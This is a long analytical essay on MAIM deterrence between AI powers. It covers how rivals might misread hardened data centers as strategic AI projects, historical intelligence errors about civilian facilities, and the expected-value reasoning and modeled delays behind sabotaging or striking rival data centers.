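A homeowner can put bars on the windows without worrying anyone but criminals. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses this example to contrast safety within a country with safety between countries, where many measures that make one state safer make others less safe. This is the *security dilemma*. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies.

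A fence around a data center can't be used to attack anyone, but under MAIM it can still make a rival less safe, because the rival relies on being able to sabotage the project. The fence obstructs the rival much as it would a burglar, though the rival believes it has good reason to get in. The company that put up the fence may never have thought about this. Jervis's earlier paper suggests that people who aren't hiding their intentions tend to assume that others see them accurately, so the company might not think to explain a precaution it considers obvious.

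The misunderstanding can grow once the rival complains. A government that thinks its defenses are obviously harmless may conclude that only an aggressor would object to them. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate hearing that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He said any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. If a Chinese official objected to a buried American training cluster, an American official might conclude that China had been planning to sabotage it. That could be true, but the plan might be a precaution against American dominance, so it wouldn't prove that China wanted a conflict.

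Protection can make a rivalry less dangerous. Jervis notes that some American defense analysts in the late 1950s and early 1960s thought both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles. A state that can survive a surprise attack has less reason to act on the first ambiguous warning. By the same logic, a government confident that its AI project would survive sabotage might respond more calmly to signs of spying. But Jervis also notes that a protected state can harm others from behind its defenses. MAIM's supporters give that danger more weight than the benefit of a calmer response.

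Widespread protection may make it harder for a peaceful state to show that it is peaceful. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that when defense has the advantage, all states are encouraged to adopt defensive capabilities, so a state must make large concessions to reveal benign motives. In the terms of the invented example, the likelihood ratio of defenses has fallen toward 1, so defenses no longer incriminate a state, but having only defenses doesn't do much to prove that it is peaceful.

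### False alarms and missed projects

In his August 2025 article for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's AI project. A *false positive* is concluding that something is present when it isn't, as in a false alarm about strategic hardening. A *false negative* is failing to detect something that is present.

In his example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling high-end chips for a nationwide cloud computing service and wrongly concludes that China is surging ahead in AI. Washington activates its sabotage plans, or they start automatically, and China may retaliate. In his example of a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first. Data-center walls, like the chips in the first example, have an ordinary use that can look like a bid for dominance.

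Arnold thinks both errors are likely because research is spread over many laboratories and could advance faster than spies can follow it. States also have reason to hide their progress. He suggests that China might release false information to appear less advanced and so avoid sabotage of its projects. If American analysts expect such deception, they may distrust an honest Chinese explanation of why a site has thick walls.

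When a government has only the same evidence to work with, reducing false alarms usually means missing more strategic sites, and catching more strategic sites usually means more false alarms. In the invented country before the drone strikes, an analyst who flagged every site with backup power would catch nearly all of the 5 strategic sites, along with about 900 commercial ones. Flagging only sites with blast-resistant or buried construction would reduce the false alarms to about 10, but the analyst would miss 3 of the 5 strategic sites. An analyst with better evidence, such as the owners' purchase orders, could make fewer errors of both kinds.

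Jervis describes a similar trade-off among diplomats. He argues that people trained to notice aggressors will rarely overlook one, but will more often mistake a state content with the status quo for an aggressor. Before the First World War, for example, permanent officials in the British Foreign Office overestimated Germany's aggressiveness.

How suspicious a government should be depends on how harmful each error is. If missing a strategic site does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, the government does better to treat a site as strategic whenever the probability that it is strategic is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is just under 5 percent, so the analyst with the old figure of 17 percent would raise an alarm, while one with the correct figure of 2 percent wouldn't. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the threshold is about 1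 percent and both would raise it.

A government that does the arithmetic correctly may therefore still raise a false alarm if it thinks that missing a rival's project would be catastrophic. Jervis similarly concedes that decision-makers who overestimate others' hostility wouldn't necessarily serve their own values by correcting the tendency, because an unnecessary arms race may seem a smaller risk than trusting an enemy. But *F* depends on what the government does after the alarm. Taking more satellite photographs is cheap, and a 2 percent chance could justify it. Mistaken threats would do much more harm, and a strike could start a war.

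### How a mistake could seem to confirm itself

Suppose an analyst wrongly reports that a commercial data center in a rival country is strategically hardened. The analyst's government begins hacking the site and recruiting its employees, and it warns the rival against further hardening. The rival's security service discovers the spying and suspects that sabotage will follow. It posts soldiers at the gate, bans most visitors and tells the company to move its most important equipment underground.

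The site is now strategically hardened, so new photographs match the original report and the analyst seems to have been right all along. The first government might then suspect other data centers in the same country. If it raised its estimate of strategic sites from 5 in 1,000 to 50 in 1,000, it would put the chance that the next commercial bunker it found was strategic at 68 percent instead of 17 percent.

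*The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains the general pattern through Jervis's *spiral model*, in which the interaction between states that seek only security can fuel competition and strain their relations. Each side in the example acts to protect itself and sees the other's response as hostile. Jervis argues that governments tend to attribute another state's hostile behavior to its motives and often fail to see that it is reacting because it fears them. The first government would probably not consider that its own spying had caused the hardening.

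Nobody has documented such a spiral around a data center. The step from danger to hardening has the best support, because both Russia and the United Arab Emirates began considering underground sites after drone attacks in 2026, though those attacks were far more alarming than the discovery of a spy would be. The first step, the analyst's mistake, is still an inference.

The visible part of the spiral would develop slowly because a new bunker takes years to build, but guards and stricter secrecy could be in place within weeks. The first response to a false alarm might therefore be to hide the permits, equipment lists and visitors that could have shown it was false. Spying could make this worse because, as Arnold points out, little separates watching a rival's progress from stealing the secrets behind it. The rival might reasonably tighten security just to prevent theft.

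Hendrycks and Khoja would want more evidence of belligerence than a bunker, including a refusal to negotiate. But a government that had just found foreign spies at a data center might refuse to admit inspectors, so a frightened state could also appear belligerent. Hendrycks and Khoja think that discussing red lines in advance should prevent such a standoff. They accept Arnold's point that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the AI race rather than MAIM.

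*Against racing to AGI* is less optimistic about deterrence. It argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe that continuing could bring sabotage or military escalation, and that eventual escalation is quite plausible if rivals don't reduce their threats. A construction manager could miss that warning and order thicker walls without knowing that a foreign government is watching. The paper also says that an unrestrained race would raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and it doesn't claim to know which path is more dangerous.

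Arnold describes a faster spiral that needs no construction. Each government fears that the other will attack once it believes its rival is close to superintelligence, so each feels pressure to attack first. A false alarm about hardening could add to that pressure by making it seem that time was running out.

Jervis was cautious about spiral theories. In 1968 he complained that their supporters offered few historical cases that the theories explained well, and that they assumed, with little evidence, that the Soviet Union was acting out of fear. His later article describes how British leaders in the 1930s, who thought misunderstanding had helped cause the First World War, underestimated Hitler by treating him as a man with limited grievances whom they could satisfy. A government that attributed every new bunker to fear could make the same mistake about a rival that was preparing to seize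 a decisive lead in AI.

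## Have states misread civilian facilities before?

Nobody has documented a government mistaking an ordinary data center for a strategically hardened one. The closest evidence concerns factories, ammunition depots, a tunnel and Cold War shelters, where officials took guards, fences, trucks or digging as signs of a hidden purpose.

These cases are famous mostly because the officials were wrong or had to defend themselves, so they show that such mistakes are possible but not how often they happen. A fair count would also have to include the sites that analysts judged correctly, and nobody has compiled one. Most of the cases also differ from the data-center problem in that officials treated protection as a clue to what a site was making, whereas under MAIM the protection itself would worry a rival.

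### The infant-formula plant at Abu Ghraib

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, American-led forces bombed a factory at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad. Iraq said the factory made infant formula. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the United States was sure it was a biological weapons facility.

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was less sure in private. It had listed the plant as suspect since April 1988, but its position paper of February 6, 1991, *Biological Warfare (BW) Association of Abu Ghurayb "Infant Formula" Plant*, calls it "not a confirmed BW plant".

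The paper says barbed wire and guard towers don't belong at a baby formula plant. In a second paper in March, DIA described a fence, four guard towers and controlled access, and called them inconsistent with a commercial venture. A partly blacked-out sentence mentions two confirmed weapons sites, apparently because they had similar security. The public text doesn't compare the plant with ordinary Iraqi factories. Iraq was a dictatorship that had recently fought an eight-year war with Iran, so guard towers may not have been unusual there.

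Iraq began to camouflage the plant in December 1990, when war looked imminent. DIA reasoned that if the plant made only baby formula, Iraq could have made it obviously civilian. That would have made sense only if Iraq trusted American pilots to spare it. A government that expects air raids has a reason to hide any factory it values, and Russia's digital ministry now proposes to hide data centers in the same way.

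The two papers describe the equipment differently. In February, DIA reported fifteen fermentors, which grow microorganisms, and filters of a kind used to contain infectious ones. The public part of the March paper mentions neither. It lists laboratories, five 27,000-liter processing tanks, dryers, packaging lines and cold storage, most of which a milk-powder factory would need. It acknowledges that all of this is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications.

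DIA's better evidence was that the plant had apparently never made any formula, although a French company had completed it in 1982 and foreign technicians kept it in perfect condition. A commercial owner would not normally pay to maintain an idle plant. DIA concluded that Iraq may have wanted the plant as a backup for its weapons plants but had never made biological agents there.

Iraq's attempt to prove its innocence made matters worse. It filmed infant formula at the ruined plant, including Nestlé products, but Nestlé denied any connection with Iraq. DIA took the film as a clumsy media stunt. It probably was one, but the plant could still have been a real milk factory.

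The contents list of UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a history of Iraq's biological weapons program by the last UN inspection body there, shows chapters on several weapons sites but none on the infant-formula plant. Inspectors who had found weapons work at the plant would have had every reason to include it, though the omission is not a finding that the plant had no role in weapons work. Mark Crispin Miller, a writer whose argument Rampton summarizes for a website critical of public relations, goes further, concluding that Iraq was telling the truth. It remains unsettled whether Iraq ever meant to hold the plant in reserve.

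### The Al-Shifa factory in Khartoum

On August 20, 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa about two weeks earlier, and the Clinton administration said the factory was helping the group obtain chemical weapons. In the White House's *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Sandy Berger and Mike McCurry* (1998), held the day after the strike, Berger called the factory a "so-called pharmaceutical company".

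The United States cited the plant's security in its public case from the start. An American statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute placed the target "within a secured chemical plant". An official quoted by The Independent said that the Sudanese military patrolled the perimeter and that the United States had seen no commercial products from the factory. He called the factory "an unusual pharmaceutical facility".

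Journalists reached the ruins within hours and began to find problems with this account. The factory didn't belong to Sudan's military industry and had been making human and veterinary medicines. People who knew it disputed that it was closed or heavily guarded. Even if soldiers did patrol it, that wouldn't show it had a military purpose, because Sudan was in a civil war and a factory full of medicines is worth guarding even in peacetime.

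The strike seems to have depended much more on a soil sample than on the guards. An agent had collected the sample near the factory, and a laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve gas VX. American officials said EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use. The agency that oversees the chemical weapons treaty contradicted them, according to a New York Times report relayed by the World Socialist Web Site (1998), a strongly partisan outlet.

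Thomas Tullius, a chemist working for the factory owner's lawyers, later had samples from 13 locations tested, including a septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole site. The World Socialist Web Site (1999) reports that several leading laboratories found neither EMPTA nor the substance it breaks down into. The owner had an interest in that result, and samples taken after the strike can't prove that the earlier one was wrong. But production on any scale would probably have left traces in the septic tank, which was still intact.

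An independent test of the original soil sample could have narrowed the dispute. Human Rights Watch (1998) asked President Clinton to support a UN inspection and to disclose how the United States had chosen its target. It later said that the US government withheld its evidence, rejected Sudan's calls for a UN investigation and refused to let an independent laboratory analyze the soil.

Britain's support for its American ally added little evidence. Hansard (1998), the record of debates in the British Parliament, shows that when Defence Secretary George Robertson was asked about Britain's evidence, he cited an American assurance that the evidence was "compelling". A third country that treated Britain's support as independent confirmation would have been relying on the same soil sample as the Americans.

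The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment of Al-Shifa, although Clinton and his senior advisers still thought they had been right. Al-Shifa was therefore probably an error, though they had not admitted it.

### Tanker trucks in Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. They estimated its stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons, up from an earlier estimate of 10 to 100, and judged that much of it was less than a year old. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, attributes the change mainly to satellite photographs of trucks.

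From March 2002, analysts saw trucks carrying material to and from Iraqi ammunition depots. At about 11 sites, they noticed what they took for signs of chemical weapons, above all the "Samarra-type" truck, a distinctive tanker that had regularly accompanied chemical shipments in the late 1980s. They also saw security patterns they associated with the Special Republican Guard, a force they believed protected weapons programs. At one site, someone had graded the topsoil, which looked like an attempt to hide something.

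The analysts first inferred that the tankers were carrying chemical weapons, then that so many trucks meant the army already had such weapons, and finally that Iraq must have restarted production within the past year. If each inference had an 80 percent chance of being right when the one before it was, the chance that all three were right would be only 51 percent. The commission criticizes the analysts for not carrying the uncertainty forward from one inference to the next, which made their final judgment look much firmer than it was.

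Some of the activity may have looked new only because the United States was taking more pictures. It more than doubled its photography of suspected Iraqi weapons sites in 2001 and 2002, and expanded the effort in March 2002, the same month the truck traffic seemed to increase. Satellites had not regularly covered Al Musayyib Barracks, one of the most suspicious sites, before then, so analysts had no baseline. Many also didn't know that the coverage had changed. A government that began photographing a rival's data centers every week after hearing a rumor of hardening could make the same mistake about guards and construction trucks.

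Other evidence seemed to support what analysts had inferred from the trucks, but it was weak too. One source described a factory producing castor oil that could be used for sarin, a nerve gas. The analysts knew that castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, but they took the report to mean that the factory could make both. One CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from confidence about biological ones, which came largely from an informant who had invented his story.

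An innocent explanation didn't necessarily help Iraq. It said the aluminum tubes it bought were for rockets, but analysts called this a "cover story" for a nuclear program. The tubes were the same size and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

The chemical weapons estimate became one part of the American case for invading Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterward, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that production had resumed. It looked into the 11 truck sites, inspected the two most suspicious in depth, and found no chemical munitions at either. American imagery specialists reexamined the photographs of Al Musayyib and concluded that they showed ordinary maintenance and logistics. The commission adds that the trucks could have been there to supply water or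 fight fires.

Although the depots were military, the analysts made the same kind of error as someone who mistakes a civilian site for a weapons plant. They assumed that a vehicle with several uses was there for the worst one. Given Iraq's record, the commission calls the belief that the country could still make chemical weapons "the only sensible conclusion", but the analysts were wrong to say, based on the photographs, that Iraq had resumed making them.

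### The tunnel at Kumchang-ri

Suspicion about a site in North Korea ended less violently. In 1998, American officials worried that a huge excavation near the village of Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometers from the country's nuclear center at Yongbyon, was for a secret reactor. Such a reactor would have broken North Korea's promise in the 1994 Agreed Framework to freeze its plutonium program.

*Kumchangni*, a Federation of American Scientists page, collects South Korean reports of a 3,000-volt fence around an artificial lake and a large military force nearby. The excavation was supposedly big enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. Kim Deog-ryong, an opposition lawmaker in Seoul, said the elite engineers, the electric wiring and a dam proved the site was nuclear. He predicted North Korea would soon have enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

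North Korea's explanations were not reassuring. According to the NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, officials first said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. The Arms Control Association reports that North Korea also called the site a matter of national security but denied that it was nuclear. After months of talks, North Korea dropped the demand for money. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States provided a pilot potato-growing project and continued large shipments of food, which the US government insisted were purely humanitarian.

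Fourteen Americans spent three days at the North Korean site in May 1999. They measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex and chose their own route through them. The State Department reported that almost all the tunnels were still bare rock and that there was no sign anyone had ever installed equipment (report reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Verdict on North Korean Facility*, 1999).

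The empty tunnels at the suspected North Korean site proved little on their own. In Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999), State Department spokesman James Rubin says that construction had not reached the stage at which anyone would expect relevant equipment. The tunnels' size and layout were more useful evidence. From these, the Americans concluded that the site was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, although North Korea could still convert it with substantial modifications. A second team found the site unchanged a year later, according to Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

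When reporters asked Rubin whether the suspicions had been founded, he declined to say, according to a US State Department transcript, but argued that the prospect of yearly visits would influence what North Korea later did with the site. Nobody has publicly established what the tunnels were for. Because North Korea linked them to national security, they are a poor example of a civilian site misread as a military one. They are better evidence that a site's visible features, in this case guards, a fence and a very large excavation, can closely match a feared purpose even when they don't reveal what the site is actually for.

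### What the KGB watched for in Washington

The Soviet Union once looked for signs of war in ordinary office life. In 1981 its intelligence services began a program called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to detect American preparations for a surprise strike. The National Security Archive (2018), which publishes declassified documents, has released the speeches in which KGB head Yuri Andropov announced the program. Its blog, Unredacted (2014), describes a top-secret telegram of February 1983 that told KGB officers in London what to report. CrimeReads says the telegram listed twenty indications of an attack and asked for close surveillance of church leaders and top bankers, along with military sites and bomb shelters.

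The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* counts 292 indicators in a later, much longer KGB list that survived in East German archives. Some would clearly be alarming, such as the removal of nuclear weapons from storage. Others, in the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), include an unusual number of cars parked outside government buildings, officials leaving dinners early, blood donation campaigns, and the closing of large museums, "maybe under the pretext of repair work".

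Several of the economic indicators resemble features of a data center, including extra physical protection for important industrial sites and fuel stocks built up to the limit of a company's storage. Another is the relocation of AT&T's telecommunications headquarters from Bedminster, New Jersey, to an underground shelter in nearby Netcong, which is the closest parallel in any of these cases to a data center in a bunker.

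The KGB did handle the shelter more carefully than a crude checklist would, because it treated a sudden move into the shelter as the warning sign, not the shelter's existence. Many other entries also depend on a change from normal behavior. But the catalogue doesn't give the normal level of most things or how often they vary for harmless reasons, such as companies filling their fuel tanks before a hurricane or hospitals appealing for blood after a train crash.

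The Soviet government did not attack during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, and historians disagree about how close it came to a dangerous mistake. The Wilson Center notes that most of the newly available East German files don't deal with the exercise. There is better evidence that the Soviet fear was real. In a study for the CIA, Fischer (1997) concludes that real fear is closer to the truth than the idea that the Soviet alert was disinformation. The National Security Archive thinks the alert reflected both fear and propaganda, and it cites a CIA article that called the Soviet fears "exaggerated" but "scarcely insane".

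The questions Moscow asked may also have shaped the reports it received. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said his colleagues sent in alarming reports they didn't believe because headquarters had asked for them. An intelligence service that tells its officers to look for signs of hardening at data centers could receive similar reports about generators and fences.

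### Soviet shelters and factories

In the 1970s, American analysts argued over the purpose of Soviet civil defense. This is the closest historical match to the data-center question because the protection was real and analysts disagreed about what it was for. The Soviet Union had built shelters for its leaders and for many factory workers, planned to evacuate its cities, and published manuals on shielding industrial machinery from blast.

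In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts reassess its evidence on Soviet strategy. The panel, known as Team B and led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, argued that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and it cited civil defense as part of the evidence. It reasoned that American retaliation would do less to deter a country that could shelter its workers and save its factories. T. K. Jones, an analyst at Boeing, supported the technical part of this argument with tests in which machinery packed in earth survived large explosions. He thought Soviet industry could recover from a nuclear war within a few years.

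The CIA's own study, *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978), agreed that the program was large but concluded that Soviet leaders could not be confident the defenses would work, and that the defenses would not embolden them to risk a nuclear attack. It estimated that blast shelters could hold 10 to 20 percent of the people in Soviet cities. It found little sign of a comprehensive effort to harden factories, and it noted that planners who were supposed to disperse industry kept putting new plants next to old ones.

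Team B could reasonably argue that a state preparing to fight a nuclear war would want shelters, and its critics could reasonably reply that a state afraid of one would want them too. Switzerland was building shelters for almost its entire population, and nobody thought it was planning to start a war. But the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, so its shelters could matter more to an enemy than Swiss ones did, whatever their purpose.

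Measurements settled part of the dispute over Kumchang-ri, but inspections could not have settled this one, because visitors could have counted every shelter and still disagreed about what Soviet leaders meant to do with them. The useful evidence was what the program left unprotected, just as exposed cooling equipment is useful evidence about a data center. Jones's tests showed that factories could protect their machines, while the CIA asked how many were doing so.

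### Civilian work that did hide weapons

Suspicion of civilian facilities is sometimes correct. In the early 1970s, around the time it signed the treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat. Officially, Biopreparat developed and made medicines and vaccines, and some of its work was civilian. But it also ran a secret weapons program, whose tens of thousands of employees worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

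Western governments had long suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but they learned the scale of the program largely from people inside it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. When American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991, Soviet officials limited their access and said the work was defensive. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons program in 1992. An analyst who accepted every civilian explanation would have missed one of the largest biological weapons programs.

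Iraq offers an even closer comparison, because its most important biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, escaped the bombing that destroyed the infant-formula factory. American intelligence had not identified the site before the war, and afterward Iraq presented it as an animal-feed factory. According to the Middle East Policy Council, Iraq had begun mass-producing anthrax there in 1989 and eventually made 8,500 liters in liquid form.

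UN inspectors who went to Al Hakam afterward didn't settle the matter quickly either. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, describes a 1994 internal UN report that concluded Al Hakam could not be used to make biological weapons. The report also cleared a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah that later got its own chapter in UNMOVIC's history of the weapons program. Some inspectors on the team were furious about the report.

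They had good reason to suspect Al Hakam. Later in 1994, other UN staff compared the equipment and growth media (nutrients for growing bacteria) that Iraq had acquired with what it could account for. Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes their finding that Iraq's biological declarations were "fundamentally wrong" and says the review strengthened the suspicion of Al Hakam. In 1995, Iraq admitted that the plant had made weapons.

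## Would a state sabotage or attack a data center on such evidence?

American-led forces bombed the infant-formula plant at Abu Ghraib although American intelligence had never confirmed that it made weapons. A government can attack a site on suspicion alone if it believes that leaving the site alone is riskier.

Suppose a government assigns a probability *p* to a data center being strategically hardened. It fears a loss *L* if a hardened site keeps working, and a strike would prevent a share *e* of that loss. Striking would also bring the government a loss *C*, including any from retaliation. The expected loss prevented is *peL*, so a strike looks worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/(*eL*). If *L* is 100 times *C*, the threshold is 1 percent when a strike prevents the whole loss and 3.3 percent when it prevents 30 percent of it.

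Ordinary data centers could meet thresholds that low. In the hypothetical country of 1,000 data centers, a site with blast-resistant or buried construction had a 2 percent chance of being strategic once drone strikes had made such construction common. The government would attack it if *e* were 1 and leave it alone if *e* were 0.3. An analyst who used the outdated figure of 17 percent would recommend a strike in both cases.

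*C* could be far higher against a nuclear power. If a strike had a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war as bad as the loss the government feared, *C* would be at least a tenth of *L*, and the thresholds would rise to 10 and 33 percent. The correct figure of 2 percent is well below both. But the analyst who used the old figure and also counted one uptime standard five times estimated 87 percent for a site whose real chance was 4 percent, and that mistake would still lead to a strike.

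*L* is easy to exaggerate, because a site that can survive an attack isn't necessarily part of a bid for AI dominance. If the government fears a loss of 1,000 times *C* but thinks only one hardened site in ten would lead to it, the *L* in the rule is 100 times *C*. A planner who uses the full 1,000 sets the threshold ten times too low.

No government is known to have published how much evidence it would need before sabotaging or attacking a data center. Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a former White House official, has urged American agencies to start assessing what intelligence would justify spying on or striking Chinese data centers, according to a South China Morning Post report quoted on *Quick Luddite Notes*, a personal blog. The executive summary of CNAS's report recommends only a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene, although OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military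 Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes the report as suggesting strikes.

### What a government gains by waiting

The rule compares striking now with never striking, and its biggest omission is the option to wait and learn more. For the site with a 2 percent chance of being strategic, with *L* at 100 times *C* and *e* at 1, striking at once prevents an expected loss of 2*C*. Subtracting *C* for the strike itself leaves a net gain of *C*.

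If a few months of investigation would reveal what the site is for, the government would strike only in the 2 percent of cases where the site was strategic. Its expected gain would be 0.02 × (100*C* − *C*), or 1.98*C*. Waiting is almost twice as good as striking immediately because the government avoids pointless strikes. Even if the government missed a fifth of strategic sites and mistook a tenth of commercial sites for strategic ones after investigating, its expected gain would still be about 1.5*C*.

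Waiting has a drawback if the strike becomes less effective in the meantime. If the investigation is perfect, waiting is still better in this example as long as *e* stays above 0.51, but an analyst who believes the 17 percent figure would favor waiting only if *e* stays above 0.95. The outdated figure therefore makes a strike look urgent as well as justified.

It is uncertain how much a government could learn by waiting. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how British and American aircraft collected radioactive samples after a secret Soviet nuclear test, and argues that a rival's progress in AI is much harder to detect. CNAS warns that the arrival of artificial general intelligence might not be observable at all. More months of photographs might therefore reveal little about how close a project is to success. They would be more useful for judging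 how well the site is protected, for example by showing whether the owner leaves the transformers and chillers exposed.

Burial seems to allow plenty of time for checking, since a bunker can take more than three years to build and an empty excavation can't train a model. But a government might fear that it could no longer do much damage once the site was finished, and feel pressure to strike before then. No source documents such pressure around a data center, so this is an inference from the rule.

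Any pressure to strike should come late in construction. A strike in the third year of digging would work about as well as one in the first, and the government would know more by then. Completion wouldn't reduce *e* to zero, because a buried cluster still has to release its heat at the surface. The bunker also matters only if it opens before the AI project succeeds. A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence within two years, in data centers that already exist, has little reason to worry about a bunker that opens in three. The most dangerous moment would be when both the bunker and the AI project seemed close to completion.

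### How long a strike would delay a rival

A quantitative model from 2026 gives some idea of how large *e* might be. It starts with a target, the amount of *effective compute* a country needs to train a superintelligent system. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, so an algorithm that achieves the same result with half the training compute doubles effective compute.

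The model then projects how much computing the United States and China will have, using a published forecast of global growth and Epoch AI's data on existing clusters. China's share of the world's AI computing falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the strikes, assuming the United States partly closes off smuggling and other routes to American chips. A separate model of software progress estimates how quickly algorithms improve with that computing. Simulated strikes remove some of a country's computing, and the delay is the extra time it takes to reach the target.

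| Simulated attack | Effect on the rival's progress |
|---|---|
| The largest data centers, with 50 to 90 percent of the country's computing | Little delay, because new chips soon make up for the losses |
| The factories that make advanced chips | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Data centers and factories together | Not much more delay at the peak, but the attack stays effective for longer |
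| Both, followed by 90 percent of all new computing each month | Much more delay, for as long as the attacks continue |

The modeler suggests treating such attacks as delaying superintelligence by roughly one to five years. No modeled attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. Even a one-time attack would involve several dozen targets, including both data centers and chip factories.

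The defender could recover much of the loss by reorganizing. In one version, the government gives the leading AI company nine-tenths of the country's surviving computing, and the company uses all of it for research. That nearly offsets the effect of the combined attack on data centers and factories. After an attack on factories alone, the leading company could have more computing than it would have had in peacetime.

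These estimates assume that the defender keeps building at the planned pace, although the modeler concedes that attacks would probably scare off private investors unless a government replaced their money. That makes the estimated delays look too short. They are also too short if AI speeds up AI research less than the model assumes. But they may be too long in another respect, because the simulated attacks always destroy the intended share of computing and real ones might not.

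If a strike can only delay a project, *e* depends on what the attacker does with the extra time. A rival that finishes three years late and then dominates everyone would still inflict most of the feared loss, so *e* would be close to zero. If the delay gave the attacker a 30 percent chance of catching up or negotiating a settlement, and otherwise achieved nothing, *e* would be 0.3. The modeler doubts that the time would be worth much, because the attack would convince the defender that it faced a serious threat. The defender would probably then disperse its projects into hardened sites under military or intelligence supervision. A mistaken strike on a commercial bunker could therefore cause the strategic hardening it was meant to stop.

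Destroying one site would usually achieve much less than the attacks in the table, unless the project depended heavily on that site. If a strike prevented 1 percent of the feared loss and *L* was 100 times *C*, the threshold would be 100 percent, so even certainty about the site wouldn't clearly justify attacking it.

A government might instead take the bunker as a sign of the whole country's intentions and consider attacking dozens of sites. The relevant probability would then be that the country is making a bid for dominance, and one buried building is weak evidence of that.

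### Whether the threat is credible

Some of MAIM's critics doubt that a state would carry out such attacks, or that the threat of them would work. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) for the research organization RAND, points out that a state loses about as much by halting its AI program as it would from a successful sabotage campaign. If it carries on, it suffers that loss only if the sabotage works, so carrying on may look like the better choice unless the attacker also threatens something else.

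*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the three, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also says that intelligence about the other side's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The essay may count hundreds of targets, rather than the model's several dozen, because the two make different assumptions about what an attacker would have to destroy. The 2026 modeler also considers a preemptive Chinese attack almost infeasible, because China would need to destroy more targets than the United States would, and its military is less able to reach them.

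Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), think a rival could deter the sabotage itself. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so even hacking a training cluster could look dangerous to China. They also note that people regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centers as unthinkable, and that MAIM depends on those attitudes changing.

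Abecassis, writing for MIRI, thinks MAIM's weakness is that sabotage slows a project without stopping it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, which he concedes are a limited sample, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept making progress. He thinks that to threaten enough harm, a state would have to put more than the AI project at risk, which would make the confrontation more dangerous. But he thinks MAIM could still work, because cautious leaders might give up a project if they thought they were very likely to lose an enormous investment.

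Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the AI race itself could lead states to escalate early or by mistake, even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry and might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja also say MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because threats tied to the riskiest methods could encourage the rival to choose safer ones.

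They don't think a threat needs a precise red line. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid, though rivals may have had no strong reason to attack it. A vague red line is also harder for a commercial operator to deal with than for a government, which can ask its rival what it will tolerate.

Two states racing toward superintelligence would probably spy on each other's data centers under any doctrine. But the doctrine can influence what the spies look for. If it treats hardening as a drastic escalation, they have a reason to look for signs of hardening, such as thick walls.

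Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later estimated probabilities for the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying all three gives about 25 percent for the whole sequence, and the first two give 42 percent for serious Chinese interference. These estimates are one researcher's judgments, and the interference could consist entirely of hacking.

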